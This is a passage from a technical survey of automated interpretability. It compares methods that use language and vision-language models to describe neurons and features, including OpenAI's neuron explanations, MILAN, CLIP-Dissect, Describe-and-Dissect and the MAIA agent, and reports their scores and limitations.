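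MILAN already included the whole first step of the GPT-4 method, in which a separate model reads a unit's exemplars and writes a phrase. Replacing the trained captioning model with GPT-4 removed the need for human-written descriptions, which mattered because nobody had collected 60,000 descriptions of language-model neurons.

OpenAI's method matches MILAN less closely in its preference for specific phrases. MILAN corrects for vagueness while choosing a label. In the basic OpenAI procedure, the explanation is scored only after GPT-4 has written it, so the score can reveal a vague explanation but not prevent one. According to the paper's credits, team member Leo Gao noticed that the explanations were overly broad.

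Two vision methods had simpler versions of simulation, which looks like the newest part of the OpenAI method. In network dissection, a concept's masks amount to a prediction of where the unit will be active. In CLIP-Dissect, a phrase's scores amount to a prediction of which images will activate the unit. Oikarinen and Weng tried several functions for comparing those scores with the unit's activations, including cosine similarity, which is close to a correlation. The OpenAI simulator can make predictions from any sentence, including one that describes a relation or an exception, whereas network dissection needs masks for each concept. The simulator also predicts activations for excerpts that the explainer wasn't given, whereas network dissection and CLIP-Dissect choose a label and measure its fit on the same images.

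### Evidence of influence

These similarities don't show that Bills and colleagues took anything from MILAN. The two papers have no authors in common. The OpenAI paper credits Nick Cammarata with the idea of having GPT-4 explain neurons, and William Saunders with the first version of simulation and scoring. Its acknowledgments include no one who wrote MILAN or CLIP-Dissect. OpenAI's summary presents the method as a way to automate the manual inspection of neurons and doesn't mention earlier automatic methods. The team knew vision units well, since Cammarata and Gabriel Goh had published a study of CLIP's neurons with other colleagues in 2021. That experience could have led them to exemplars and short descriptions independently of MILAN.

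Lee and colleagues, who include Oikarinen and Weng of CLIP-Dissect, soon pointed out the likeness. They mention automatic explanations for vision models, starting with network dissection, and call the OpenAI method "a similar approach". This shows that people who knew the vision work saw a resemblance, but it is not evidence of where the idea came from.

The vision methods' influence on later work is documented. Sarah Schwettmann co-authored both MILAN and the neuron descriptions that Choi and colleagues published at the research organization Transluce. Choi and colleagues present their method as an adaptation of the OpenAI procedure and of a later system that used language models to explain vision units. But they also cite MILAN as a precedent for open-ended descriptions, and they cite network dissection, Mu and Andreas's formulas and MILAN as evidence that the strongest exemplars are informative.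 They thank Steven Bills, Saunders and MILAN's co-author Jacob Andreas for comments.

Lee and colleagues, who include the CLIP-Dissect team, found the list of tokens and activations long and hard to read. They tried showing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the plain text instead, with brackets around the most active tokens or a list of those tokens at the end. Using the plain text with only the list at the end cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, it also raised the score on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125, but with GPT-4 it made no significant difference to the score. Choi and colleagues at Transluce cite Lee and colleagues for the similar marks they put within the text, which show where a neuron is active, as MILAN's highlighted regions do in images.

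### High scores and wrong explanations

An explanation with a score above 0.8 can still be wrong about much of what the neuron does. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, treated the explanations of 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with scores that high as classifiers. If an explanation is right, the neuron should be active on every phrase the explanation covers and on nothing else.

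For each explanation, GPT-3.5 listed 20 matching words or phrases and put them into sentences. Neurons were active on 64% of these phrases (the precision). Huang and colleagues also searched a large body of text for phrases that activated each neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged that the explanations covered 50% of them (the recall). The harmonic mean of precision and recall, called F1, averaged 0.56 over the 300 neurons, while explanations paired with random neurons scored zero. One neuron, explained as "years, specifically four-digit years", was active on 1959 but not on 2003, and was also active in a sentence about making a website more attractive.

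Explanations can score highly despite these errors because half of the excerpts used for scoring contain the neuron's strongest activations and the rest are random, so they seldom include a text that fits the explanation but leaves the neuron inactive. Within the 300, the score was almost uncorrelated with F1 (−0.1), though a weak correlation is expected when all the scores lie between 0.8 and 1.

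The recall figure may be somewhat unfair to the explanations, because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, while GPT-4 had written the explanations from each neuron's strongest responses. The precision figure is harder to excuse, because an explanation that names years should at least be correct about years.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons do what their explanations suggest. GPT-2 XL might complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons represent the year, giving them the activations they have for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. Huang and colleagues tried such swaps in tasks that involved numbers, verb tenses and capital cities, using the neurons whose explanations best matched the concept. On most tasks, swapping these neurons' activations changed the answer about as often as swapping those of random neurons.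 Neurons chosen by explanations about numbers did better than random ones, but far worse than neurons chosen by a simpler method, which looks for activations that correlate with the relevant tokens. Changing a single neuron did not have the expected effect in any task.

This second result counts against using the explanations to decide which neurons to edit. It counts less against the explanations themselves, because OpenAI had said that they covered only which texts activate a neuron, not how the neuron affects the rest of the model. For example, a neuron that activates on periods might help the model capitalize the next word or count sentences.

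Another criticism is that explanations in English can be ambiguous. More than 30% of them contain the phrase "related to". The explanation "mentions of pizza and related food items", for example, leaves it unclear whether pasta or flour should activate the neuron. Another, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", leaves it unclear whether question marks should. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language may be a better medium, but that would give up the main advantage of free text, which is that anyone can read it.

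OpenAI had already acknowledged part of this criticism in its summary, writing that even high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text. Two members of the team, Saunders and Henk Tillman, also discussed the evaluation with Huang and colleagues. The most substantial response came from Choi and colleagues at Transluce, who accept that existing explanations are often imprecise and so generate many candidates and keep the best. But they still choose by a correlation on 20 of the excerpts that activate the neuron most strongly and 5 random ones, so they can miss a phrase that matches the explanation but leaves the neuron inactive. They report "bible" neurons that are active on texts unrelated to the Bible, and call for a score based on precision.

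### Training the describer again

Choi and colleagues at Transluce returned to MILAN's practice of training a model to describe neurons, but without human descriptions. GPT-4o-mini generated 50 candidate explanations for each of 2,000 random neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A simulator scored the candidates by how well they predicted the neuron's activations, and the best ones became the training data. The team then trained GPT-4o-mini to produce such an explanation directly from a neuron's exemplars.

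The number of candidates matters because explanations of the same neuron vary widely in score. For one neuron in the last layer, the explanation "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while another that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. With 50 candidates, the trained model did as well as the untrained one would with an estimated 150.

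Choi and colleagues described all 458,752 neurons in this way, choosing the best of 25 candidates for each, at about 4.6 cents per neuron. For 100 random neurons, they compared the model's explanations with those of an expert on their team, who saw the same exemplars and could revise each explanation after seeing its score. The model's explanations scored 0.61 on average and the expert's 0.55. That reverses the OpenAI result, but the simulator was trained on explanations from a similar model and may have favored that style. With Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a simulator without that training, the averages were 0.38 and 0.34. The model also had 25 attempts per neuron, while the expert made about three.

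Other researchers explained the features of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set, in the hope that each feature has a single meaning. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open pipeline that explains these features with language models. Their organization, EleutherAI, estimated that it could explain 1.5 million features of GPT-2 for $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Work on neurons has also continued. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), who also include Schwettmann, found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's neurons give as sparse a description of its computations as autoencoder features do.

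*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the exemplars. Its describer receives only the vector that defines a feature, inserted where a word would normally go. It learns from existing explanations of some features, then describes features it has never seen. The paper, which Andreas co-wrote, cites both MILAN and the OpenAI method as sources for its automatic feature descriptions.

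On 1,550 features of Llama-3.1-8B that were not in the training data, a describer built from the same model scored 0.45 on simulation. The existing reference explanations of those features scored 0.43. Copying the explanation of the most similar training feature scored only 0.34, so the describer had learned to do more than look up explanations from its training data.

Li and colleagues argue that a model has privileged access to its own workings and can therefore learn to explain itself better than another model can. A describer built from a different model of the same size, Qwen3-8B, scored 0.41 on features but only 0.21 on complete activation vectors, compared with 0.50 for Llama-3.1-8B on those vectors. Some of this gap may arise because a model must learn to convert another model's vectors before it can use them. When Li and colleagues trained the conversion beforehand for the much larger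 Llama-3.1-70B, its score on complete vectors rose from 0.13 to 0.34, and its score on features matched the smaller model's.

In 2026, researchers began to train the describer and its judge together. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the design, which *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) described later that year. A verbalizer receives the activation vector at one token and writes a text about it. A reconstructor receives only the text and tries to recover the vector. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies the design to Qwen3-8B, and the verbalizer's reward increases as the squared error of the reconstruction decreases.

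Like the simulator, the reconstructor predicts activations from text, but it predicts an entire vector at one token instead of one neuron's activations over many tokens. MILAN used PMI for a similar reason, but it did not involve recovering the exemplars from the text.

According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), training these systems by prediction was unstable until both parts had first learned from Claude's summaries of the text before each token. Any standard based on prediction also has the weakness described in the paper's title, since a text may contain enough clues to identify a vector without explaining it.

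### Scores since 2023

Average simulation scores have risen a good deal, but each study used different units and a different simulator:

| Study | Units | Simulator | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-2 XL neurons | GPT-4 | 0.15 |
| Lee and colleagues, 2023 | Random GPT-2 XL neurons | GPT-3.5 | 0.12 |
| Choi and colleagues, 2024 | 100 random Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct neurons | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, untrained | 0.38 |
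| Choi and colleagues, 2024 | The same 100 neurons | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained | 0.61 |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | 1,550 Llama-3.1-8B autoencoder features | Trained on feature explanations | 0.45 |

The explanations and neurons are the same in both rows from Choi and colleagues, so the difference in scores shows how much the simulator matters. Even a score of 0.61 leaves most of a neuron's behavior unpredicted. The square of a correlation is the share of variance that a straight-line fit accounts for, which is 37% for a score of 0.61 and 2% for a score of 0.15.

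Natural language autoencoders do not fit in this table because they describe whole vectors rather than units, and their standard measure is the fraction of variance that the reconstructed vectors capture.

The OpenAI prompt also remains in use. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the features of language models, offers a modified version with newer models on its *oai_token-act-pair* page. For one Llama feature, o4-mini with this prompt named a single protein complex, PRC2, and its role in modifying histones. GPT-5 with the same prompt described specialized scientific jargon and acronyms, especially in molecular biology. A third explanation, from Gemini 2.0 Flash with a different prompt, says only "scientific texts". All three could be true of the strongest exemplars, but they lead to very different predictions of how strongly the feature would activate on a paper about astronomy.

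## Language models as describers of vision units

A general vision-language model takes in images and text and answers in text. It can describe a unit without the human descriptions that MILAN learned from or the word list that CLIP-Dissect needs. The user shows it the unit's exemplars and asks what they have in common. The answer will be fluent even if it is wrong. Some methods return the answer unchanged, others check it on newly generated images, and the most elaborate let the model run its own experiments and revise its description.

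### Describing exemplars without a test

Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, trained sparse autoencoders on the image encoders of two open vision-language models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3. Their units are the autoencoder features, each of which corresponds to a direction in the encoder's activations. As a baseline, they used the simplest approach, taking the five images with the highest average activation for each feature and having the same vision-language model describe the highlighted element in one sentence.

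They evaluated a description by generating images from it and testing whether those images activate the feature more than random ImageNet photographs do. They measured this with AUC, as INVERT does, where 0.5 is chance.

The method used to highlight a feature's active region affects the description. A mask hides the inactive parts of each image, while a heatmap tints the active parts and leaves the rest visible. In a middle layer of Gemma 3, descriptions had an AUC of 0.72 with masks and 0.79 with heatmaps. But heatmaps slightly lowered the IoU between the feature's active region and the region that a segmentation model found for the description, from 0.21 to 0.20. The visible surroundings may explain both results, because they help the model recognize what the image shows but also let it name the main object instead of the highlighted part.

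In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) report a gain from heatmaps in a different setting, describing features from the language half of a vision-language model. Many of these features respond to spatial relations, such as which way an object is facing. GPT-4o-mini received up to five images with the accompanying questions and wrote one sentence per feature. It then judged which new examples fitted the sentence, from a mix of random examples and ones that activated the feature. Adding heatmaps of the most relevant attention heads raised the F1 score of these judgments by about 0.2, though Naghashyar and colleagues call these results early.

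GPT-4o-mini also had the heatmaps when it judged the examples, so part of the gain may come from easier judging rather than better descriptions. In a follow-up (*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, 2026), Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues treat the automatic descriptions only as a qualitative check and review them by hand.

### Steering a blank image

Ferrando and colleagues' main method uses no exemplars. They give the vision-language model a plain white image and add the feature's vector v to the encoder's activations h at every position of one layer:

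h ← h + αv

The constant α sets the strength of the change and was chosen on a validation set of 500 features. The model then describes the "highlighted element" in an empty image, so whatever it reports should come from the added vector.

They also tried a combination, in which they add the vector while the model looks at the five exemplars. The AUCs were:

| Description based on | Gemma 3, middle layer | Gemma 3, later layer | InternVL3, middle layer |
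|---|---|---|---|
| Steered blank image | 0.675 | 0.773 | 0.655 |
| Exemplars with heatmaps | 0.791 | 0.857 | 0.775 |
| Exemplars with heatmaps, steered | 0.838 | 0.908 | 0.833 |

Steering alone does worse than exemplars but still carries information about the feature. When Ferrando and colleagues added random vectors of the same length instead, the AUC fell to 0.44. Part of the gap between steering and exemplars may come from the measure, because the AUC depends on what activates the feature, which is what exemplars show, while steering shows what the feature leads the language model to report.

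A blank image has no surroundings to mislead the describer. For one feature that responds to branches, the exemplars led to the description "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". Steering produced a description of thin, intertwining branches with berries, and combining the two methods produced "Flowering tree branch". Ferrando and colleagues looked for this pattern among the 300 features where the two methods differed most in IoU. For Gemma 3, 125 of these features had a heatmap-based description of an animal and a steered description of a background. With masks, the number was 23. The counts rely on the steered descriptions being correct, and the features were chosen for disagreement, so the counts illustrate a kind of error but don't show how common it is.

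Steering also needs no probing set and takes less compute, since the model processes one image per feature instead of five. But the method works only if a language model can already use the encoder's output as input, which rules out an ordinary classifier such as a ResNet-50.

A language model can also describe things that have no basis in the feature. Given the white image without any added vector, the two smaller versions of Gemma 3 correctly described blank white space, but the largest described a stylized bird in flight. The largest version still gave the best steered descriptions, which improved with model size from 4 to 12 to 27 billion parameters. The prompt may also encourage vague descriptions, since it includes the instruction to "favor a more general interpretation".

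Comparing the two sources is a partial safeguard. Exemplar-based descriptions had higher AUCs when they were similar in meaning to the steered ones, so agreement is a reason for more confidence.

### Choosing among candidates with generated images

Describe-and-Dissect, the method of Bai and colleagues, tests several descriptions before it returns one. It uses only existing models and has three steps.

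First, the method crops the regions where the unit is most active. For each strongly activating image, it finds the threshold that best separates the active from the inactive part of the activation map, draws boxes around the active regions and adds these crops to the probing set. It also keeps the whole images because a crop can be too small to recognize. For one unit, the crops led to misleading captions, but the whole images clearly showed dogs.

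Whole images can also mislead. For a unit in the network's first layer, crops led to the description "blue" and whole images to "aquatic". Bai and colleagues prefer "aquatic" as more nuanced, but "blue" is more likely to be right in such an early layer, and "aquatic" resembles CLIP-Dissect's "underwater" error.

In the second step, the captioning model BLIP describes each of the images and crops that activate the unit most. GPT-3.5 strips unnecessary detail from the captions, then writes five candidate labels of one to five words, each meant to cover what most of the captions have in common. GPT-3.5 receives only the captions, so it can't recover a detail that BLIP leaves out. For example, if the captions mention only men in suits, no candidate will mention their bow ties.

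In the third step, Describe-and-Dissect tests the five candidates. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, makes ten images for each candidate, and the method ranks all 50 by how strongly they activate the unit. It then averages the squares of each candidate's five best ranks. The candidate with the lowest average gets 4 points, the next gets 3, and so on down to 0. The method multiplies each candidate's points by the average CLIP similarity between its images and the unit's exemplars, and returns the candidate with the highest product.

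Suppose the five best images for "bow ties" rank 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7, and those for "formal wear" rank 3, 6, 8, 9 and 10. The averages of the squared ranks are 19 and 58, so "bow ties" gets 4 points and "formal wear" gets 3. If their similarities to the exemplars are 0.60 and 0.70, multiplying points by similarity gives scores of 2.4 and 2.1, and "bow ties" wins. If the second similarity were above 0.80, "formal wear" would win, even though its images activate the unit less. Bai and colleagues also tried scores based on activation alone and found almost no difference in how people rated the labels.

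### How people rated Describe-and-Dissect

Bai and colleagues had crowd workers compare the labels of four methods for 800 units of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 200 units of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. Workers saw ten strongly activating images and rated, from 1 to 5, whether each label accurately described most of them. They also picked the best label:

| Method | ResNet-50, rating | ResNet-50, chosen as best | ResNet-18, rating | ResNet-18, chosen as best |
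|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network dissection | 3.14 | 13% | 3.33 | 13% |
| MILAN | 3.21 | 13% | 3.14 | 13% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.67 | 23% | 3.52 | 19% |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 4.15 | 51% | 4.14 | 55% |

Describe-and-Dissect's lead is large, but the setup favors it somewhat. The comparison used the images with the highest average activation, which is how Describe-and-Dissect selects its own exemplars. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that images with the highest maximum activation would probably have suited MILAN better. Vague labels also carry no penalty, since "colorful objects" may be accurate for all ten images. However, Describe-and-Dissect also did better than MILAN on the earlier task of finding units for new classes, where vagueness is a handicap, so its advantage does not come only from vague labels.

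The test with generated images accounts for little of this lead. In a separate study of 200 ResNet-50 units, labels chosen by the test averaged 3.97, compared with 3.84 for the first candidate GPT-3.5 wrote. In the first of the four layers, the test made no difference. It sometimes replaced an uninformative label with a useful one, such as "Visual Elements" with "colorful festive settings". Raters saw only natural exemplars, so they could not tell whether the test had corrected a label that fitted the exemplars by coincidence.

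Free captions added little on the final layer, where the correct labels are the class names. When Bai and colleagues replaced BLIP's captions with single words that CLIP chose from a list of 20,000, the resulting labels' similarity to the class names fell only from 0.46 to 0.45, compared with 0.28 for MILAN's labels. A word list suits this layer because class names are short and mostly name single objects. In hidden layers, Bai and colleagues found that single-word captions made the labels much less expressive, but they show this with examples rather than a score.

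The test requires a lot of computation because, at 50 generated images per unit, a layer of 2,048 units needs 102,400 images. Bai and colleagues suggest skipping the third step to save computation, and the small difference in ratings would justify this for many purposes.

A label that fits its exemplars may still be of little use. Bai and colleagues labeled the units of a ResNet-50 that sorts satellite images into ten types of land cover, probing it with satellite images, ImageNet and Broden. The most common label in the last group of layers was "fishing", which was assigned to 42% of the units. Removing all of those units did not change the accuracy on any class. The label may be correct for ordinary photographs, but it doesn't help explain how this network classifies land.

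### Descriptions of monkey neurons

Describe-and-Dissect always selects one of its five candidate descriptions, even if none of the candidates' images activates the unit much. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) used a test that a description can fail in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*. They described 438 neurons in macaque V1, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex, and 205 in V4, an intermediate stage.

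Because a monkey can view only a limited number of images during a recording, Lad and colleagues used "digital twins", networks trained on each neuron's recorded responses to predict how it would respond to any image. They ran 1.2 million ImageNet images through the twins and selected the 15 with the highest predicted response for each neuron. For neurons that are usually somewhat active, they also selected the 15 predicted to suppress the response most.

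As in Describe-and-Dissect, Lad and colleagues first converted the images to text. They did this because vision-language models are poor at comparing many images at once, especially when the shared feature is something like an orientation. Gemini 3.0 Pro captioned each image in enough detail for someone to recreate it, then compared the captions and wrote a hypothesis about what activates or suppresses the neuron. The long captions reduce the risk of omitting the feature the neuron responds to.

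To test a hypothesis, Gemini turned it into several prompts for an image generator, Imagen 4.0. Language is imprecise about position and size, so a search then shifted, rotated and rescaled each generated image to find the version with the most extreme predicted response. Lad and colleagues recorded whether the best image passed a given percentile of the neuron's responses to natural images. Random images went through the same search for comparison:

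| Best image reaches | V4, from hypothesis | V4, random | V1, from hypothesis | V1, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% of responses | 96.1% | 8.8% | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| Top 1% | 84.4% | 0.0% | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| Bottom 5% | 97.6% | 13.3% | 56.6% | 23.5% |
| Bottom 1% | 78.9% | 0.0% | 47.8% | 4.0% |

The percentages give the share of neurons that pass. The large gap between the hypotheses and random images shows that the hypotheses contain information about what the twins respond to. Suppression in V1 was the exception, perhaps because words and image generators can't specify such simple patterns precisely enough. The V1 hypotheses named edges, orientations and levels of detail, which decades of experiments have shown to affect how V1 neurons respond.

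A hypothesis can pass the test and still be incomplete. The top 5% of 1.2 million images is 60,000 images, while the hypothesis came from the top 15. Because only the best image counts, a hypothesis that is too broad can pass if one of its images happens to contain the right feature. For one V4 neuron, Gemini correctly identified a round, glossy, eye-like form, and the generated images showed it, but they did not capture that background color did not affect the neuron.

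The more serious objection is that Lad and colleagues tested the hypotheses on the twins, not on the monkeys. They kept only neurons whose responses the twin predicted with a correlation above 0.4. That was 84% of the recorded neurons in V1 but only 52% in V4, so the high V4 figures leave out nearly half of the neurons. Each V4 twin is also a weighted combination of features from a ResNet-50. The V4 experiment therefore shows directly that a language model can describe such combinations in a vision network. Whether the descriptions also hold for the monkeys' neurons depends on how closely the twins match them. Twins of a similar design have predicted real responses in earlier experiments, which is encouraging but does not replace recording from the neurons themselves.

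Lad and colleagues add that ImageNet, or data much like it, shaped every part of the procedure. Gemini, Imagen and the ResNet-50 may agree about an image because they were trained on similar photographs. The random images also came from ImageNet, so this shared training data can't explain the whole gap. But the hypotheses might fail on drawings or scientific images.

### Agents that choose their own experiments

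Lad and colleagues had Gemini write each hypothesis once, without revising those that failed. An agent can revise its hypotheses because it is a language model that calls tools and uses the results to choose what to try next.

Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), four of whom had worked on MILAN, built the *FIND* benchmark to test how well agents do this when the right answer is known. It contains more than 2,000 functions that take numbers or text, and an agent can study a function only by giving it inputs and reading the outputs. For example, one function returns a country's capital, or "undefined" if the country is in South America. An agent that tries only European countries will miss the exception.

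Some of the functions imitate units. Of these, 140 return a high value for words related to one concept, such as plants, and a low value for other words. Another 60 return a high value for words related to either of two concepts, as a polysemantic unit would. The language model Vicuna-13B computes the values. The imitation is reasonably reliable, since the values average 0.85 for words that people associated with the concept and 0.08 for words that belong to other concepts.

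The best agent did better than methods that received preselected inputs, but it still failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Agents often found the general rule and missed local exceptions. Exemplar-based methods have the same weakness, although the agents were free to look for exceptions. The 48% figure dates from 2023, and current language models are much more capable.

### MAIA

Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to vision in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*. The paper again shares four authors with MILAN. Atkinson and Feucht describe the agent, MAIA, as an extension of OpenAI's neuron explanations that adds image tools and repeated experiments.

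MAIA consists of GPT-4V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI, and a set of tools that GPT-4V uses by writing short Python programs. The tools can retrieve the 15 ImageNet validation images that activate a unit most, generate images from text, and edit an image according to an instruction. For any image, they can also return the unit's activation and show where in the image the unit is active. GPT-4V records the results and uses them to plan the next experiment.

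An invented run for a unit that responds to bow ties shows the loop. The activations are made up, but Rott Shaham and colleagues do show MAIA comparing a bow tie on a pet with one on a child:

| Round | Images | Activation | Account afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exemplars, mostly men in dinner jackets | 7 to 9 | Formal menswear |
| 2 | Generated: man in a dinner jacket with an open collar | 0.8 | |
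| | Generated: dog wearing a bow tie | 7.9 | |
| | Generated: child in a T-shirt and bow tie | 7.4 | Bow ties |
| 3 | Edited: an exemplar with the bow tie removed | 0.5 | |
| | Edited: a gift box with a ribbon bow added | 3.1 | Bow ties and, more weakly, other bows |

Bow ties and dinner jackets nearly always appear together in the exemplars, so no describer could tell from those images which one the unit responds to. The second round separates the two. The edit in the third round is an even better comparison because it leaves most of the image unchanged. In one of the paper's real experiments, MAIA added antelope horns to a horse, a combination unlikely to appear in any photograph in the probing set.

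### MAIA compared with MILAN and human experts

Rott Shaham and colleagues had MAIA and MILAN describe 100 units in each of three networks: a ResNet-152 classifier, DINO and the image encoder of a CLIP model. Human experts also described a quarter of these units, using the same tools as MAIA.

To compare three descriptions of each unit, Rott Shaham and colleagues had GPT-4 write 14 image prompts per description, or 42 per unit. Seven were for images that should activate the unit according to the description, and seven were for images that should not. A separate copy of GPT-4 then matched each description with the seven prompts it most implied and the seven it least implied. The researchers used an image generator to make the pictures and measured how strongly each one activated the unit.

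Images matched to MAIA's descriptions activated the units more than images matched to MILAN's in all three networks, and often about as much as images matched to the experts' descriptions. Rott Shaham and colleagues found a similar result for artificial units whose correct descriptions were known, which they built from a segmentation model that finds whatever a text prompt names.

The tie with the experts is the more informative result, because both sides had the same tools. MAIA differs from MILAN both in being able to experiment and in using GPT-4V, a much stronger model than MILAN's small captioner, so comparing them can't separate the two effects. The score may also favor MAIA, because it refined its descriptions on generated images like those in the test. Rott Shaham and colleagues caution that the procedure mainly ranks methods against one another. The best description can still be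 poor if none of them leads to a relevant prompt.

### Confirmation bias and cost

An agent that chooses its own evidence can end up testing only cases that fit its hypothesis. Suppose MAIA's hypothesis is that the unit in the example responds to dogs in bow ties. If it generates only images of dogs in bow ties, every image will activate the unit and the wrong hypothesis will seem correct. It has to test an image of a bow tie without a dog to find the mistake.

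MAIA has one tool meant to limit this bias, which uses a new copy of GPT-4V, with no record of the earlier experiments, to describe the highlighted regions or summarize what several images share. The new copy starts without a hypothesis, but MAIA still controls when it is used and which images it receives. Rott Shaham and colleagues found that MAIA needed human guidance to avoid confirmation bias and drawing conclusions from too few images.

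Researchers have kept MAIA's design and updated the model behind it. The agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) can write several blocks of code per experiment and reuse results from earlier ones, and it can run on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a compact version of MAIA with vision-language models that run on the user's hardware. The agent is instructed to conclude after 25 rounds.

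At that limit, labeling a layer of 2,048 units could take 51,200 rounds, each with a call to the model and often new images. CLIP-Dissect, Oikarinen and Weng's method, takes minutes for several layers, so an agent makes more sense for a few important units than for a whole network. Attempts to save computation can also make the bias worse. The *AnyBottle* prompt includes instructions to run small experiments, with one to three prompts or edits at a time, and to stop when confident.

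## Do free-text labels agree with segmentation-based labels?

No study appears to have counted how often network dissection and an open-vocabulary method give the same unit the same label across a large sample of hidden units. Researchers usually compare each method's labels with human descriptions or known correct answers, and we can infer little from those scores about how often the methods agree. For example, Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect and network dissection on 267 units with known answers. CLIP-Dissect labeled 155 correctly and network dissection labeled 117 correctly. The two methods could have agreed on as few as 5 units or as many as 229, depending on which units each got right and whether their wrong labels matched.

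La Rosa and Gilpin did not compare their labels with CLIP-Dissect's. They argue that correlation-based and overlap-based methods have different goals, and that there is no established protocol for comparing them.

Yan and colleagues express most labeling methods as a single search, which helps to explain where disagreements can come from:

label = the concept c in C with the highest sim(f, c; D)

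Here f(x) is the unit's activation on image x, c(x) is the probability that image x shows the concept, C is the concept set and D is the probing set. Network dissection takes c from human masks and measures similarity with IoU, while CLIP-Dissect takes c from CLIP and uses SoftWPMI. Two methods can therefore disagree because they use different concept sets, probing sets, sources of c or similarity measures. A comparison is easiest to interpret if it changes only one of these.

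### The same search with different masks

La Rosa and Gilpin's comparison of human outlines with CAT-Seg's masks comes closest to this ideal, because only the masks differed. The two sets of formulas had the following share of concepts in common:

| Activation range | Shared concepts |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 86% |
| 2 | 91% |
| 3 | 82% |
| 4 | 70% |
| 5 (highest) | 56% |

The high figures for the lowest ranges mean little, because many units there get the search's default formula regardless of what they respond to. The two defaults differ by only one concept, so the 86% mostly measures how similar the defaults are.

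Agreement is lowest in range 5, the range closest to what network dissection labels. Changing only the masks replaced almost half of the concepts in that range but changed the average IoU little, so two labels can have similar scores and still name different concepts.

Some of these differences are trivial. For one unit, the label was "CD player" with human outlines and "video player" with CAT-Seg's masks. La Rosa and Gilpin think both labels probably refer to the same kind of object, a media player, which the annotators and the model categorized differently.

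To find out how common such cases are, they used WordNet, a database that links English words to more general ones. When a concept appeared only in the formula from human outlines, they looked for a broader word that covered both it and a concept in the other formula, skipping words as general as "container" or "structure". If they found one, they merged the concepts under it, generated new masks and searched again. Three rounds reduced the list from 150 concepts to 101.

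They sorted the remaining mismatches by how often the two concepts appeared together in the images that the formula covered:

| Relation between the mismatched concepts | Share of all concepts |
|---|---|
| A broader word covers both | 4% |
| Together in more than 75% of the images | 8% |
| Together in more than 50% of the images | 17% |
| Seldom or never together | 19% |

La Rosa and Gilpin attribute the first two rows, 12% in all, to differences in the level of detail. That fits "mountain" and "hill", one of their examples from the second row, but not "traffic light" and "road", which are different things that appear in the same photographs. The 4% is probably too low, though, because WordNet had no suitable broader word for some near-synonyms, such as "cushion" and "pillow".

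The four rows add up to 48%, but only 44% of the concepts differ. The last three rows alone add up to 44%, so the reported 56% agreement may already count the merged concepts as shared.

The mismatches in the last two rows matter most because a broader word would not fix them. La Rosa and Gilpin trace them to gaps in the concept set. In one example, the two formulas named different concepts and applied to different photographs, but all of the photographs contained a similar visual pattern. No category name described that pattern, so each search returned a different substitute. Neither label was right, and they would have matched only by coincidence.

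CAT-Seg used only the annotators' own category names in this experiment. A method that also changes the vocabulary and the measure of fit would probably match network dissection's exact labels less often.

### Hidden units side by side

Oikarinen and Weng print the labels of three methods next to one another for a small number of hidden units. These are five of them, from a late layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 and an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet:

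| Unit | Network dissection | CLIP-Dissect | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, unit 432 | attic | attic | rooms |
| ResNet-18, unit 453 | car | chevrolet | vehicles |
| ResNet-50, unit 0 | purple | purple | purple and red objects |
| ResNet-50, unit 168 | lined | stripes | horizontal stripes |
| ResNet-50, unit 38 | veined | snorkeling | fluorescent blue and green objects |

Network dissection and CLIP-Dissect use the same word for two of the five units. A reader would probably accept "lined" and "stripes" as a third match. "Car" and "chevrolet" are harder to judge, because they fit many of the same photographs but predict different responses to a Toyota. Only the labels for unit 38 have nothing obvious in common, though MILAN's description suggests why CLIP-Dissect produced "snorkeling", since underwater photographs are blue and green.

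Oikarinen and Weng chose these units because either network dissection or CLIP-Dissect gave them especially high scores, so the labels of ordinary units probably agree less. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods for Hidden Neuron* (2024) applies CLIP-Dissect and concept induction to a whole layer, the 64 hidden units of a ResNet50V2. Concept induction is a different method from network dissection, but it also relies on labeled images.

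Exact agreement is a strict standard, because both methods sometimes give a unit a different label when the probing images change. Suppose both methods had the same most common label for every unit, and each labeled the units from its own random draw of images. At the rates Yan and colleagues measured on a ResNet-50, both would return that label only about 53% of the time (0.79 × 0.67), if each method's departures from it were independent of the other's.

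### Agreement with human descriptions

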